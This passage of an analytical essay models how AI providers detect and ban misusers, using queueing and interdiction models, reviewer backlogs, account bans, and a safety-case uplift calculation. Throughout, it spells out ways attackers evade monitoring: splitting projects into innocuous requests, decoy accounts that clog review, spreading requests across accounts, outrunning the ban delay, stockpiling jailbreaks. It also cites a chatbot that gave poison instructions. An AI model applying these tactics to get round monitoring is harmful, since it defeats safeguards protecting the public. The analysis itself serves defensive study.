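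The same calculation applies to an AI provider. Suppose a monitor has a 30 percent chance of recognizing an attacker's project on day 3, when the requests are still vague, and a 97 percent chance on day 9, when the attacker asks for the finished product. The provider stops 30 percent of ten-day projects if the ban comes 2 days after the alarm, and 98 percent if it comes half a day after. If we replace the two checks with a constant detection hazard of 0.2 per day and keep the 2-day delay, the EASI sum becomes 1 − e^(−0.2 × 8) = 0.798, which is the probability of prevention in the running example.

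Like the hallway barrier, slowing an account down as soon as it raises an alarm delays the attacker while somebody reviews the account. If the attacker in the running example works at a quarter of the normal speed during the 2-day review, the completion probability falls from 0.202 to 0.150. Suspending the account would lower it to 0.135, so slowing the account down achieves about four fifths of the benefit. It also lets an honest user who raises a false alarm keep working. OpenAI already does something similar for single answers. As a first, mild measure against a suspicious user, it may hold back an answer while it runs additional checks, and show it only if it passes.

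EASI evaluates one path at a time, so the user has to choose which path to evaluate. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, which describes a later version for personal computers, recommends examining every path at a simple site and using a larger model to find the most vulnerable ones at a complex site. For AI misuse, each path is a way of dividing a project into requests. An attacker who knows roughly what the monitor looks for will put the recognizable requests last, after the critical detection point. A provider that measured its detection probabilities on attackers who did not do this would overestimate its chance of stopping one who did.

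### When the investigators are busy

EASI assumes that guards are always free to respond. Kaplan drops this assumption in a model of undercover agents who look for terrorist plots. The model is a queue in which the plots are the customers and the agents are the servers, except that the agents first have to find the customers. An agent who finds a plot stays with it until the authorities stop it, and cannot search for others in the meantime.

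In Kaplan's main example, terrorists begin 100 plots a year, and an undetected plot takes a year on average to end in an attack. There are 30 agents. Each free agent finds any given plot at a rate of 0.1 per year, and each detected plot occupies an agent for three months on average.

In the long run, half of the agents are busy. The 15 free agents together give each undetected plot a detection hazard of 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 per year, while its hazard of ending in an attack is 1 per year. With two exponential clocks, detection comes first with probability

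1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6.

The agents therefore detect 60 plots a year. Each plot occupies one agent for a quarter of a year, which keeps 60 × 0.25 = 15 agents busy, as assumed. If detected plots took up no time, all 30 agents would be searching, the detection hazard would be 3 per year, and they would stop 3/(3 + 1) = 75 percent of plots. The time spent handling detected plots lowers that share by 15 percentage points, to 60 percent.

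The loss grows as the number of plots rises. If plots doubled to 200 a year, Kaplan's equations imply that about 22 agents would be busy and the share of plots they stop would fall to 44 percent. Successful attacks would nearly triple, from 40 to 112 a year. These are long-run averages, and Kaplan calculates that a newly deployed force of agents needs about two years to get close to them.

*Staffing models for covert counterterrorism agencies* (Kaplan, 2013) builds on the queue to calculate how many agents an agency needs to prevent a chosen fraction of attacks. With the parameters of the 2010 example, stopping a share p of plots takes 10p/(1 − p) agents to search and 25p agents to handle the plots they find.

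| Share of plots stopped | Agents searching | Agents busy with detected plots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 23 | 113 |
| 95% | 190 | 24 | 214 |

The number of busy agents cannot exceed 25, because there are only 100 plots a year. Almost all additional staff are there to find the last few plots sooner. An AI provider has a large advantage here, because software does most of its searching and can watch every account at once.

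### False leads

The agents in the basic model never make mistakes. Kaplan's extended version adds false leads, which also occupy an agent until the agent realizes they are false.

If free agents pick up false leads at rate φ and clear them at rate η, false leads have the same effect on the number of plots stopped as multiplying each agent's detection rate by η/(η + φ). Suppose each free agent in the example picks up four false leads a year and needs three months to clear one. The factor is then 4/(4 + 4), or one half. The share of plots stopped falls from 60 to 48 percent, even though the agents are just as skilled as before, because about nine of them are following innocent people.

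Kaplan illustrates the extension with suicide bombings in Israel. Between 2000 and 2007, an average of 19 a year succeeded, and figures from the Israel Security Agency suggest that the authorities stopped another 66 a year, or 78 percent of the total. Kaplan assumes there were 50 undercover teams, because the real number is secret, and that only one in ten of the cases they pursue is real. In the model, 37 teams are then following false leads at any time, 4 are on real plots and 9 are searching. If there were no false leads, the same equations imply that the 50 teams would stop about 95 percent of bombings, and about 4 or 5 a year would succeed instead of 19. The size of this gain depends on the two assumptions, but the example shows how much false leads can matter even to an agency that already stops most attacks.

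Terrorists have a reason to create false leads, and Kaplan mentions deliberate disinformation as one source of them. The same tactic might be cheaper against an AI provider. A group could open a few hundred decoy accounts and use them to send requests that look alarming but are of no use to anyone. Reviewers would have to spend time on each decoy, while the group would pay for little more than the account.

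### The queue at an AI provider

In Kaplan's model, searching stops when all the agents are busy, but an AI provider's classifiers keep raising alarms however busy the staff are. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that simultaneously monitor an ongoing conversation for different kinds of violation. Their alarms wait for a reviewer, so a shortage of reviewers lengthens the enforcement delay but doesn't change the detection rate.

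According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then assess it in context, including the user's behavior over time. They may find a violation, pass the case on for closer review, dismiss it, or give it low priority. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once staff determine that a user has committed a bannable offense, but it does not state how long a flag waits for a reviewer. The few reviewers face millions of messages and are falling behind, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

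A textbook queue shows how the wait depends on the workload. Suppose one team handles serious cases one at a time, in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per day, and handling times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one day. The average time from alarm to ban is then 1/(1 − *a*) days. The table shows the results for the attacker in the running example, who needs 10 days and faces a detection hazard of 0.2 per day.

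| Cases per day | Average time from alarm to ban | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 days | 0.221 |
| 0.8 | 5 days | 0.406 |
| 0.9 | 10 days | 0.600 |

The first row has the same average delay as the running example and nearly the same completion probability. Increasing the caseload by an eighth, from 0.8 to 0.9 cases a day, doubles the delay. A team that is busy 90 percent of the time may look efficient to a manager, but three in five attackers finish before it bans them, so it is worth paying for reviewers to have some idle time.

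Large teams handle random fluctuations better, but they have trouble with surges. Say a team can review 1,000 alarms a day and normally gets 800. Then a new jailbreak spreads online, and 1,400 alarms arrive each day for ten days. By the end, 4,000 alarms are waiting, so a new one waits four days for review to start, and clearing the backlog takes another 20 days. With the usual two days of review, the delay at the peak is six days. An attacker who faced that delay throughout would finish with probability 0.449, up from 0.202.

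If the surge never ends, and 1,100 alarms arrive each day while reviewers can handle 1,000, the wait grows by one day every ten days. After 80 days the wait reaches eight days, and any attacker who needs ten days of work can then finish before the ban, even if their first request sets off the alarm.

Reviewer workload affects which alarm rule stops more attackers. In the previous section's comparison, with a two-day delay, 1.7 percent of attackers finished under a one-flag rule and 23 percent under a three-flag rule. But the one-flag rule also caught about eight times as many honest users, which gives the same reviewers about eight times as much work. If that work pushes the delay above seven days, the one-flag rule lets more attackers finish than the three-flag rule does with a two-day delay. At eight days, 36 percent finish under the one-flag rule.

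*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models the same problem for social media posts. Software selects posts for human review, and congestion delays the reviews. The delay depends on which posts the software sends and which it schedules first. Sending fewer posts shortens the wait but leaves more posts without human review. It also gives the software fewer human decisions to learn from, and the posts that reviewers see are not a random sample. The proposed algorithm balances these losses against the harm from delay.

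Review order is probably the easiest thing to change. If 5 percent of alarms concern possible weapons work and reviewers always take those first, those alarms will wait very little, even during the surge described above. The backlog will then consist of spam and similar cases, where a few more days of delay do limited damage. This only works if the software ranks serious alarms correctly, and if an attacker splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces, the resulting alarms will end up at the back of the queue.

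### Suspending first and reviewing afterwards

A provider can also suspend an account as soon as an alarm goes off and have a person review it later. The enforcement delay is then close to zero, which lowers the completion probability in the running example to 0.135, and a surge no longer helps the attacker. However, honest users who set off an alarm lose access until someone reviews their accounts.

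The number of honest users affected depends on what share of alarms are real. If one in ten is real, stopping one more attacker this way means that about 120 honest users lose two days of access. If one in a thousand is real, about 13,000 do. Either number may be acceptable for stopping someone who is assembling a biological weapon, but neither is acceptable for stopping a spammer.

OpenAI's rules for developers are much stricter with single users than with whole organizations. OpenAI can block a user after a single high-confidence violation and currently has no way to unblock them. An organization that repeatedly sends risky requests first gets error messages and a warning email, and loses access to the model only if the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days. The difference makes sense, because cutting off an organization also cuts off all of its honest customers. If the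 model kept answering during those seven days, however, an attacker in the running example would finish with probability 0.549, so stopping the attacker in that period depends mostly on the error messages.

Biology requests get a mix of both approaches. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the system first blocks a suspicious answer, which triggers an automated review, and people review the case when needed. Losing one answer harms an honest biologist much less than losing the account, so the provider can block an answer on weaker evidence than a ban requires.

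Reviewing bans afterwards still takes people, because some users appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that from July to December 2025 the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. That is about 7,900 bans and 280 appeals a day. If each review took 15 minutes, Anthropic would need roughly 250 reviewers working eight hours a day, including weekends, to check every ban, or about nine to check only the appeals. Many of the banned accounts had nothing to do with dangerous misuse, since the total also includes breaches of the terms of service and use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

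Anthropic reversed only 0.12 percent of its bans, and 3.3 percent of those that users appealed. The number of reversals is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong, because many people who lose an account by mistake will open another one or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. The figures also come from a mixture of alarms that Anthropic considered good enough for a ban. If it suspended accounts on weaker evidence, more of the suspended users would be innocent, presumably more of them would appeal, and the nine reviewers would soon be too few.

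A provider sometimes has a reason to delay a ban. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps of an investigation as detecting the activity, investigating it, identifying who is behind it where the evidence allows, and then banning the accounts. Banning one account early may warn the attacker before investigators have found the others. Kaplan makes a similar point about agents who have discovered a plot and wait to collect more evidence. The attacker may finish during the delay, so the provider needs an estimate of the attacker's completion time. Slowing the account down in the meantime would reduce that risk, although an alert attacker might notice.

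### A ban is not an arrest

Kaplan's model also assumes that once agents detect a plot, the authorities always stop it in time, so only undetected plots can lead to attacks. A provider cannot make this assumption. Stopping a plot takes three months on average, but in the model this time only adds to the agents' workload and is not an enforcement delay during which the attacker can still succeed.

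This assumption may be roughly right for terrorism, because an agent inside a plot can see how close it is to an attack and call in the police early, but it is a poor one for an account that stays open during review. Suppose detected plots in the example could still end in an attack at the usual rate of 1 per year, while the authorities stop them at a rate of 4 per year. The authorities would then stop only 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of detected plots. If agents still spent three months on each case, the share of all plots stopped would fall from 60 to 48 percent.

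The loss is far greater when the attacker is fast. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an intruder who started with one stolen developer token and had full administrative control of a victim's cloud environment about three hours later. In another breach, the attacker stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of gaining access. Reviewers who take two days cannot interrupt attacks like these, so the critical detection point lies before the first request. Only an automatic response can stop the first victim's losses, but a later ban can still do a good deal to protect the next victims. One attacker in the report used a stolen API key, the code that gives a program access to the AI model, for roughly three weeks and targeted several other organizations with it.

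Stopping someone also means different things in the two settings. Aragon's slides divide the guards' response into interruption (reaching the intruder in time) and neutralization (winning the confrontation that follows). EASI calculates only interruption and assumes that the guards can at least delay the intruder until help arrives. Kaplan's terrorists end up under arrest or otherwise out of action, whereas a banned user only loses access to one company's model.

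*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of cases from the summer of 2025. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, mostly poisons, and it patiently gave them instructions at a high-school level. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the instructions accurate enough to kill. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such cases to the police when it considers the danger credible and real.

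OpenAI says it refers cases to law enforcement when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no baseline for comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were most of the serious cases or a small part of them.

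Referrals matter for a race model because the police have more time than the provider. A ban is useless once the attacker has the last answer, but an attacker who still needs two months to buy materials and work in a laboratory can be arrested in that time. In the running example, 86 percent of attackers set off an alarm during their ten days of work, and 80 percent are banned in time. The alarms for the remaining 6.7 percent come in the last two days, so these attackers have everything they wanted from the model when their accounts close, and only a referral can still stop them.

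## Attackers who return after a ban or change their pace

The calculations so far apply to an attacker with one account and a fixed way of working. But a banned attacker may open another account, and one who expects to be monitored may work faster or slower. The completion probability for a single account can then make a provider look much safer than it is.

### What a ban takes away

A ban can end the attempt, send the attacker back to the start, or only delay the attacker. If it ends the attempt, the attacker in the running example finishes with probability 0.202.

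Now suppose the attacker can open a new account but has to redo all ten days of work. Each account is then a fresh try with the same chance of success, s = 0.202. At least one of n accounts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ,

which for five accounts is 1 − 0.798⁵ = 0.676.

An attacker who keeps all progress after each ban fails with n accounts only if those accounts last less than ten days in total. Each account lasts at least as long as the 2-day enforcement delay, so five accounts are always enough.

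| Accounts available | Finishes if each ban wipes out progress | Finishes if the attacker keeps progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.492 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.676 | 1 |

An attacker who never runs out of accounts or patience always finishes eventually, so the better measure is how long that takes. Say each replacement account costs 3 days. If bans wipe out progress, the attacker needs 1/0.202 = 4.95 accounts on average, and so 3.95 replacements. An account is in use until the work is done or the ban comes, which takes 2 + (1 − e^(−1.6))/0.2 = 5.99 days on average. The average total is therefore

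4.95 × 5.99 + 3.95 × 3 = 41.5 days.

If the attacker keeps their progress after a ban, the total is 10 days of work plus 3 days for each ban. The probabilities of at least one, two, three and four bans are 0.798, 0.337, 0.047 and 0.001. The average number of bans is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1.184 before rounding, so the average total is 10 + 3 × 1.184 = 13.6 days.

Better detection delays the attacker much more if bans wipe out progress. Doubling the detection rate to 0.4 per day then raises the average time from 41.5 to 178 days, compared with an increase from 13.6 to 15.6 days if progress survives a ban. If progress survives, even an instant alarm on every account would raise the average only to 22 days, because the attacker would still get two days of work from each of five accounts. With the original detector, the average would rise almost as much, to 21.8 days, if replacing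 an account took 10 days instead of 3.

Whether an attacker keeps their progress after a ban depends on where it is stored. Information usually survives a ban, as the simulation toolkit of the rocket builders in Yemen did. Progress is lost when it exists only inside the account, as with an agent's working files on the provider's servers or a long conversation in which the model has gradually become more cooperative. Progress is also lost if the attacker needs ten uninterrupted days of access to a working system, because an interruption restarts the count.

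Many projects lie in between. If the attacker can save the work once, at the halfway point, the average time drops from 41.5 to 21.7 days, which removes most of the ban's effect. An attacker who tries jailbreaks until one works has no progress to lose. If the working time is exponential with an average of 10 days, the average total is 13.6 days whether or not the attacker has to start over after a ban.

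Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a large-scale case in which attackers kept their progress after bans. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. The companies that did this to Claude bought access through resellers who run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each banned account with a new one. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. Banning a single account barely slows such a network, because the answers already collected remain useful and replacing the account takes almost no time.

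Bans may not be worth their cost if attacks simply begin again. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, considers a computer system that is either normal, under attack or compromised. During an attack, the defender can wait or respond, and a response sometimes sends the attacker back to the start. After a compromise, the defender resets the system. Responses and resets both have a cost, and even with perfect detection, waiting sometimes has the lower long-run cost. Suppose an attack begins with probability 0.1 per period and, once begun, succeeds with probability 0.1 per period. Suppose also that a reset always works and costs ten times as much as a response. By Kreidl's formulas, responding then lowers the long-run cost only if each response has at least a 19 percent chance of stopping the attack.

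That reasoning may suit spam, which the provider can clean up afterwards, but not weapons instructions, which no reset can take back. Kreidl finds that when a compromise is catastrophic and a reset may fail, the best policy is to reset as soon as an attack begins. For an AI provider, this means suspending the account at the first reliable alarm.

### Stopping the person as well as the account

Identity checks make it harder to get another account. Let q be the probability that a banned attacker manages to return. If bans wipe out progress, the probability P of ever finishing satisfies P = s + (1 − s)qP, because the attacker either finishes on the current account or has to return and start again. Solving for P gives

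P = s / (1 − q(1 − s)).

If the attacker keeps their progress after a ban, P is the average of q^N, where N is the number of bans that would interrupt ten days of work. With q = 0.5, the attacker finishes with probability 0.336 in the first case and 0.511 in the second. With q = 1, both probabilities are 1, and the checks can only lengthen the 3 days that a replacement takes.

Linking accounts means recognizing that a new account belongs to someone the provider has already banned. This raises the detection hazard for replacement accounts and shortens their review. Suppose linked accounts set off an alarm after 2 days on average, and the ban follows half a day later. An attacker with five accounts who loses progress at each ban finishes with probability 0.229 instead of 0.676. If the attacker keeps progress, the probability falls only from 1 to 0.90, because five short-lived accounts still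 usually last ten days in total.

Linking also lets the provider add up flags across accounts. In the earlier example of 100 harmful requests with a 5 percent chance of a flag on each, an attacker using one account escapes a three-flag rule with probability 0.118. If the attacker splits the requests evenly across five accounts that the provider treats as unrelated, the probability that no account reaches three flags is 0.675. Linking the accounts lowers the probability of escape to 0.118 again. Under a one-flag rule, linking doesn't change the probability that every account escapes, because a single flag on any account is enough to trigger the rule.

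A referral to the police can stop the person. If the police stop a fraction a of banned attackers before they can resume, q becomes q(1 − a). An identity check also changes q, but only a referral still helps once the attacker has the last answer.

The February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows that banning an account may not stop an attacker. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police, because the activity fell below its threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for detecting repeat violators had missed. The attacker may not have needed ChatGPT, in which case no ban could have prevented the attack. A referral might have, though nobody can know how the police would have responded.

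### Choosing a pace

Now let the attacker choose how fast to work. Let W be the amount of work, measured in days at the usual pace, and let v be the chosen pace, so that the job takes W/v days. A simple assumption is that the detection hazard at pace v is

a + b × v^β.

Here a is the part of the hazard that does not depend on activity, such as the risk from scheduled checks or outside tips. The other part grows with activity, and β determines how quickly. β is 1 if every request carries the same risk of a flag, and greater than 1 if bursts of activity stand out from normal use.

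Multiplying the hazard by the duration gives the total hazard over the whole job:

W(a/v + b × v^(β − 1)).

The first term always shrinks as the attacker speeds up, because a shorter job leaves less time for scheduled checks and tips. If β is at most 1, the second term does not grow, so the attacker does best by working as fast as possible. At β = 1, the total approaches Wb as speed increases. This is the risk from the requests themselves, which the attacker cannot avoid by changing pace.

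If β is greater than 1, the second term grows with speed, and the total is lowest at an intermediate pace:

v* = [a / (b(β − 1))]^(1/β).

Without the constant part a, this pace would be zero, and the attacker could make detection as unlikely as desired by working slowly enough. Checks that do not depend on activity are therefore valuable even if they rarely catch anyone, because they make it risky to work slowly.

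An enforcement delay of m days changes the result for fast attackers. The completion probability becomes

exp(−(a + b × v^β)(W/v − m)) if W/v > m, and 1 otherwise.

An attacker who works at pace W/m or faster finishes within the delay and so succeeds whatever the values of a, b and β. The table uses the running example, with the hazard of 0.2 split equally between the two parts (a = b = 0.1).

| Pace | Days needed | β = 1, no delay | β = 1, 2-day delay | β = 3, no delay | β = 3, 2-day delay |
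|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.105 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.202 | 0.135 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.223 | 0.407 | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.287 | 0.779 | Below 0.0001 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.301 | 1 | Below 0.0001 | 1 |

For β = 3 and no delay, the attacker's best pace is 0.79, which gives a completion probability of 0.151. With the delay, an attacker working at four times the usual pace almost always fails, but one working at five times the usual pace cannot fail.

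A provider whose past attackers all worked at pace 1 would measure a hazard of 0.2 per day and calculate a completion probability of 0.202. Those data fit β = 1 and β = 3 equally well, but an attacker who doubled the pace would finish with probability 0.407 if β = 1 and 0.067 if β = 3. Because past cases may all come from a single pace, the provider should test several and evaluate its defenses at the pace that gives an attacker the best chance of finishing.

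The worst pace also depends on what the provider allows. If a usage limit holds everyone to twice the usual pace, an attacker's highest probability of finishing with the delay is 0.407 for β = 1 and about 0.207 for β = 3. If the provider instead cuts the delay to half a day, an attacker at five times the usual pace finishes with probability 0.407 for β = 1 and almost never for β = 3, but a still faster attacker could finish within the half day.

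Adding investigators is a poor way to stop fast attackers. In *Optimal control of a terror queue*, Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) weigh the damage from attacks against the cost of undercover agents over time. They find it makes sense to deploy many agents against moderately efficient terrorists but relatively few against highly efficient ones, because agents achieve little against them. Few agents are also enough against inefficient terrorists, who give agents many opportunities to find them. An AI provider could assign fewer investigators to the fastest attacks and spend the savings on automatic blocking.

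### Opponents who anticipate each other

In the pace calculation, the attacker responds to a fixed defense. *Socially efficient detection of terror plots* (Kaplan, 2015) instead models terrorists who choose how often to attack while expecting the state to respond as well as it can.

The model assumes proportional hazards, which Kaplan (2013) explains in the abstract of a talk, *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots*, as the chance of detecting a plot at any moment being proportional to the chance of an attack at that moment. If the detection hazard is always k times the attack hazard, the state detects a plot before the attack with probability k/(k + 1). This probability doesn't depend on how long plots take or how much their durations vary. A plot that moves twice as fast also has twice the detection hazard, as in the pace formula with a = 0, β = 1 and no delay.

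This also explains Kaplan's calculation, reported in *Modeling terrorism* (2014), an article from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80 to 89 percent. Doubling the agents doubles k from 4 to 8, which raises the rate from 4/5 to 8/9.

A small example shows why terrorists might hold back. It uses the search rates from Kaplan's earlier example, ignores the time agents spend on plots they have found, and assumes that preventing one attack is worth the yearly cost of ten agents. Against 100 plots a year, the state should employ 90 agents, who stop 90 percent of the plots, so 10 attacks succeed. Against 400 plots, it should employ 190 agents, who stop 95 percent, so 20 succeed. Four times as many plots produce only twice as many successful attacks, so if every plot uses up people and money, at some point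 another one is not worth attempting.

This restraint requires a group large enough to affect the state's staffing. Most people who misuse an AI model act separately and have no reason to hold back so that others face fewer reviewers. A company that runs thousands of accounts might have a reason to hold back.

Farhang and Grossklags model an endless contest for control of a computer system. The attacker tries to take it over and the defender checks it, each at regular intervals. When a check reveals a takeover, the defender restores the system and the attacker has to start again. Each side's score is the share of time it controls the system, minus the cost of its moves.

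If the defender checks often enough, its share of control is

1 − (t_D/2 + d + r)/t_A,

where t_A is the time between attacks, t_D the time between checks, d the detection time and r the reaction time. The protection time p, which the attacker needs to break in, does not appear. The model assumes that a check cannot reveal an attack in progress, so after a successful break-in the attacker waits half an interval on average for the next check, however long the break-in took. If checks are rare, the defender's share is instead (t_A + 2p)/(2t_D), and only the protection time can improve it.

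Suppose an attacker takes 3 days to break in, and the defender takes 10 days to detect the attack and 1 day to react. If attacks come every 40 days and the defender checks every 20, the defender controls the system 47.5 percent of the time. Halving the detection time raises this to 60 percent, but doubling the break-in time has no effect. If attacks come every 20 days and the defender checks every 40, the defender's share is 32.5 percent. Doubling the break-in time now raises it to 40 percent, and halving the detection time has no effect.

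A defender who rarely checks the system should therefore make it harder to break into, and one who checks often should speed up detection and response. The formulas do not carry over directly to AI accounts, because a provider's monitor can catch attackers while they are still working. A longer job gives the monitor more chances to catch them, however often it checks.

### Saving an attack for the right moment

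An attacker can also choose when to begin. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies a government that knows a secret way into an opponent's computers. Using it now may reveal it, but if the government waits, the opponent may find and fix the weakness first.

Two probabilities describe this choice. Persistence, P, is the chance that the method will still work in the next period if the government does not use it now, and stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if the government does. The stakes vary from period to period, and the government acts only when they reach a threshold T. If w is the value today of one unit of gain in the next period, the method is worth

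V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)],

where s now stands for the current stakes and G(T) is the average gain when the government acts.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die and w = 0.9. If stealth is half of persistence, a method with persistence 0.1 is worth using on any roll, but one with persistence 1 is worth saving for a roll of 4 or higher. With persistence fixed at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 instead lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because a method that is likely to survive use need not be saved.

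Attackers also have more reason to wait when very high stakes are possible but rare. If the six outcomes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4, the best policy under the formula is to wait for one of the top three outcomes. With the ordinary die, the best policy is to act on any of the top four. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that an attacker whose stakes never change, such as a criminal who sells stolen card numbers, does best to use the method immediately and for as long as it works.

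Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers had also made it hard to notice, and it went undetected for 17 months. Because the stakes were high too, the model predicts immediate use, which is apparently what happened. Such cases make the model plausible but do not test it, since Axelrod and Iliev judged the probabilities afterwards.

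The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI models. A jailbreak may stop working as safeguards improve, but if it survives, it will unlock a more capable model later. The essay assumes that the chance of survival halves every h months and that the value of misuse grows by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

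2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

and the best wait is h/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative.

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling. With that value, an attacker does best to use a jailbreak immediately if its half-life is less than about 3 months. If the half-life is 12 months, waiting 13 months is best. The jailbreak then has only a 47 percent chance of still working, but its expected value is 1.9 times what it would be today.

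These waiting times depend heavily on the assumptions. If the value of a success to the attacker also halves with each year of delay, the best wait in the 12-month example drops from 13 months to about 4. If the value of misuse doubled with every doubling of capabilities, instead of growing by one unit, any jailbreak with a half-life above 4.3 months would be worth saving indefinitely. The essay also leaves out stealth. An attacker whose jailbreak is likely to survive use can use it both now and later.

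Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Axelrod and Iliev's model would predict this lack of delay for an attacker with steady stakes and plenty of replacement accounts. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence, which would be hard to find if the stockpiling were successful.

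Even a few such groups would matter for a race model. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low. A provider that estimates completion times from past bans makes this mistake. Its records would include attackers who needed 100 requests over ten days, but not one who is saving a universal jailbreak, needs 20 requests, and will finish within the 2-day delay.

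## A published model that turns safeguard tests into yearly risk

A provider can estimate how quickly a better-prepared attacker would finish by paying people to attack its safeguards and timing them. Its records of past bans cannot show this. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues for a hypothetical AI assistant includes an "uplift model" that converts these times into expected damage per year. In this model, safeguards and bans make the work take longer, and an attempt fails if the attacker gives up before finishing.

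The model covers only novices, meaning people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. Most of the paper doesn't specify the kind of harm, but the formulas refer to "PPP synthesis", which presumably means making a potential pandemic pathogen.

### From attempts to yearly damage

The model has seven inputs. Experts on the threat estimate the first four, and they use tests of the AI's dangerous capabilities to estimate the next two. The last comes from testing the safeguards. The values on the right are invented for a small example.

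| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | 10 |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | $1 billion |
| T | Time an attacker will invest | 40 days (half of attackers), 100 days (30%) or 200 days (20%) |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days without the AI assistant | 0.02 percentage points per day after the first 20 days |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after t days with an unprotected assistant | 0.1 percentage points per day after the first 20 days |
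| Q | Requests per day to an unprotected assistant | 2 |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Half a day per request |

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p(t) f_T(t) dt.

Here f_T(t) dt is the share of attackers who invest between t and t + dt days. If p(t) is the chance that the work is complete by day t, the integral is P(C ≤ T). This is the core formula of a race model, except that T is the time an attacker is willing to invest rather than the time until a ban.

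To find the chance of success with safeguards, p_post, the model stretches the curve for the unprotected assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who has obtained r answers has made the same progress as someone who used an unprotected assistant for r/Q days, but has also spent E(r) days on evasion. In the example, 100 answers take 50 days of ordinary work and 50 days of evasion, so after 100 days the attacker has made as much progress as they would have made in 50 days with an unprotected assistant.

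| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 50% | 0.4% | 2% | 0% |
| 100 days | 30% | 1.6% | 8% | 3% |
| 200 days | 20% | 3.6% | 18% | 8% |
| Average | | 1.4% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| Yearly damage | | $140 million | $700 million | $250 million |

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, which comes to $110 million a year. An assistant without safeguards would add $560 million a year, so the safeguards remove about 80 percent of the uplift.

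Clymer and colleagues' printed formula for the risk without AI uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant. They apparently meant p_none, because they define it but never use it, and their text describes the calculation given here. As printed, the formula would give an uplift of 250 − 700 = −$450 million. Because safeguards only add time, the uplift could never be positive, and every assistant would pass.

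Even the corrected formula can give a negative uplift. In the example, attackers who invest 40 days have a 0.4 percent chance of success without AI but no chance with the safeguarded assistant, because they spend half their time on jailbreaks. If evasion took five days per request, nobody using the assistant would succeed, and the uplift would be −$140 million. The assistant would seem to protect the public by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers may waste their time this way, but a safety case should not count on it. A simple correction is to give each group the higher of its two chances of success, with or without the assistant. This raises the uplift in the example from $110 million to $130 million.

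The formula also treats E(r) as a fixed number, although it is a random variable. Suppose half of the attackers have a jailbreak that takes no time to use, and the other half need a full day per request. The average is still half a day, but the average chance of success is 4.2 percent instead of 2.5 percent. By the original formula, the uplift is $277 million instead of $110 million. The safeguard test produces a separate curve for each tester, so a developer can avoid this error by calculating the risk for each curve and then averaging the results.

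### Timing the people who attack the safeguards

The test uses a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would have to ask. The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to get those requests answered. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). Each red-teamer's results form a safeguard evasion cost curve, which relates the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

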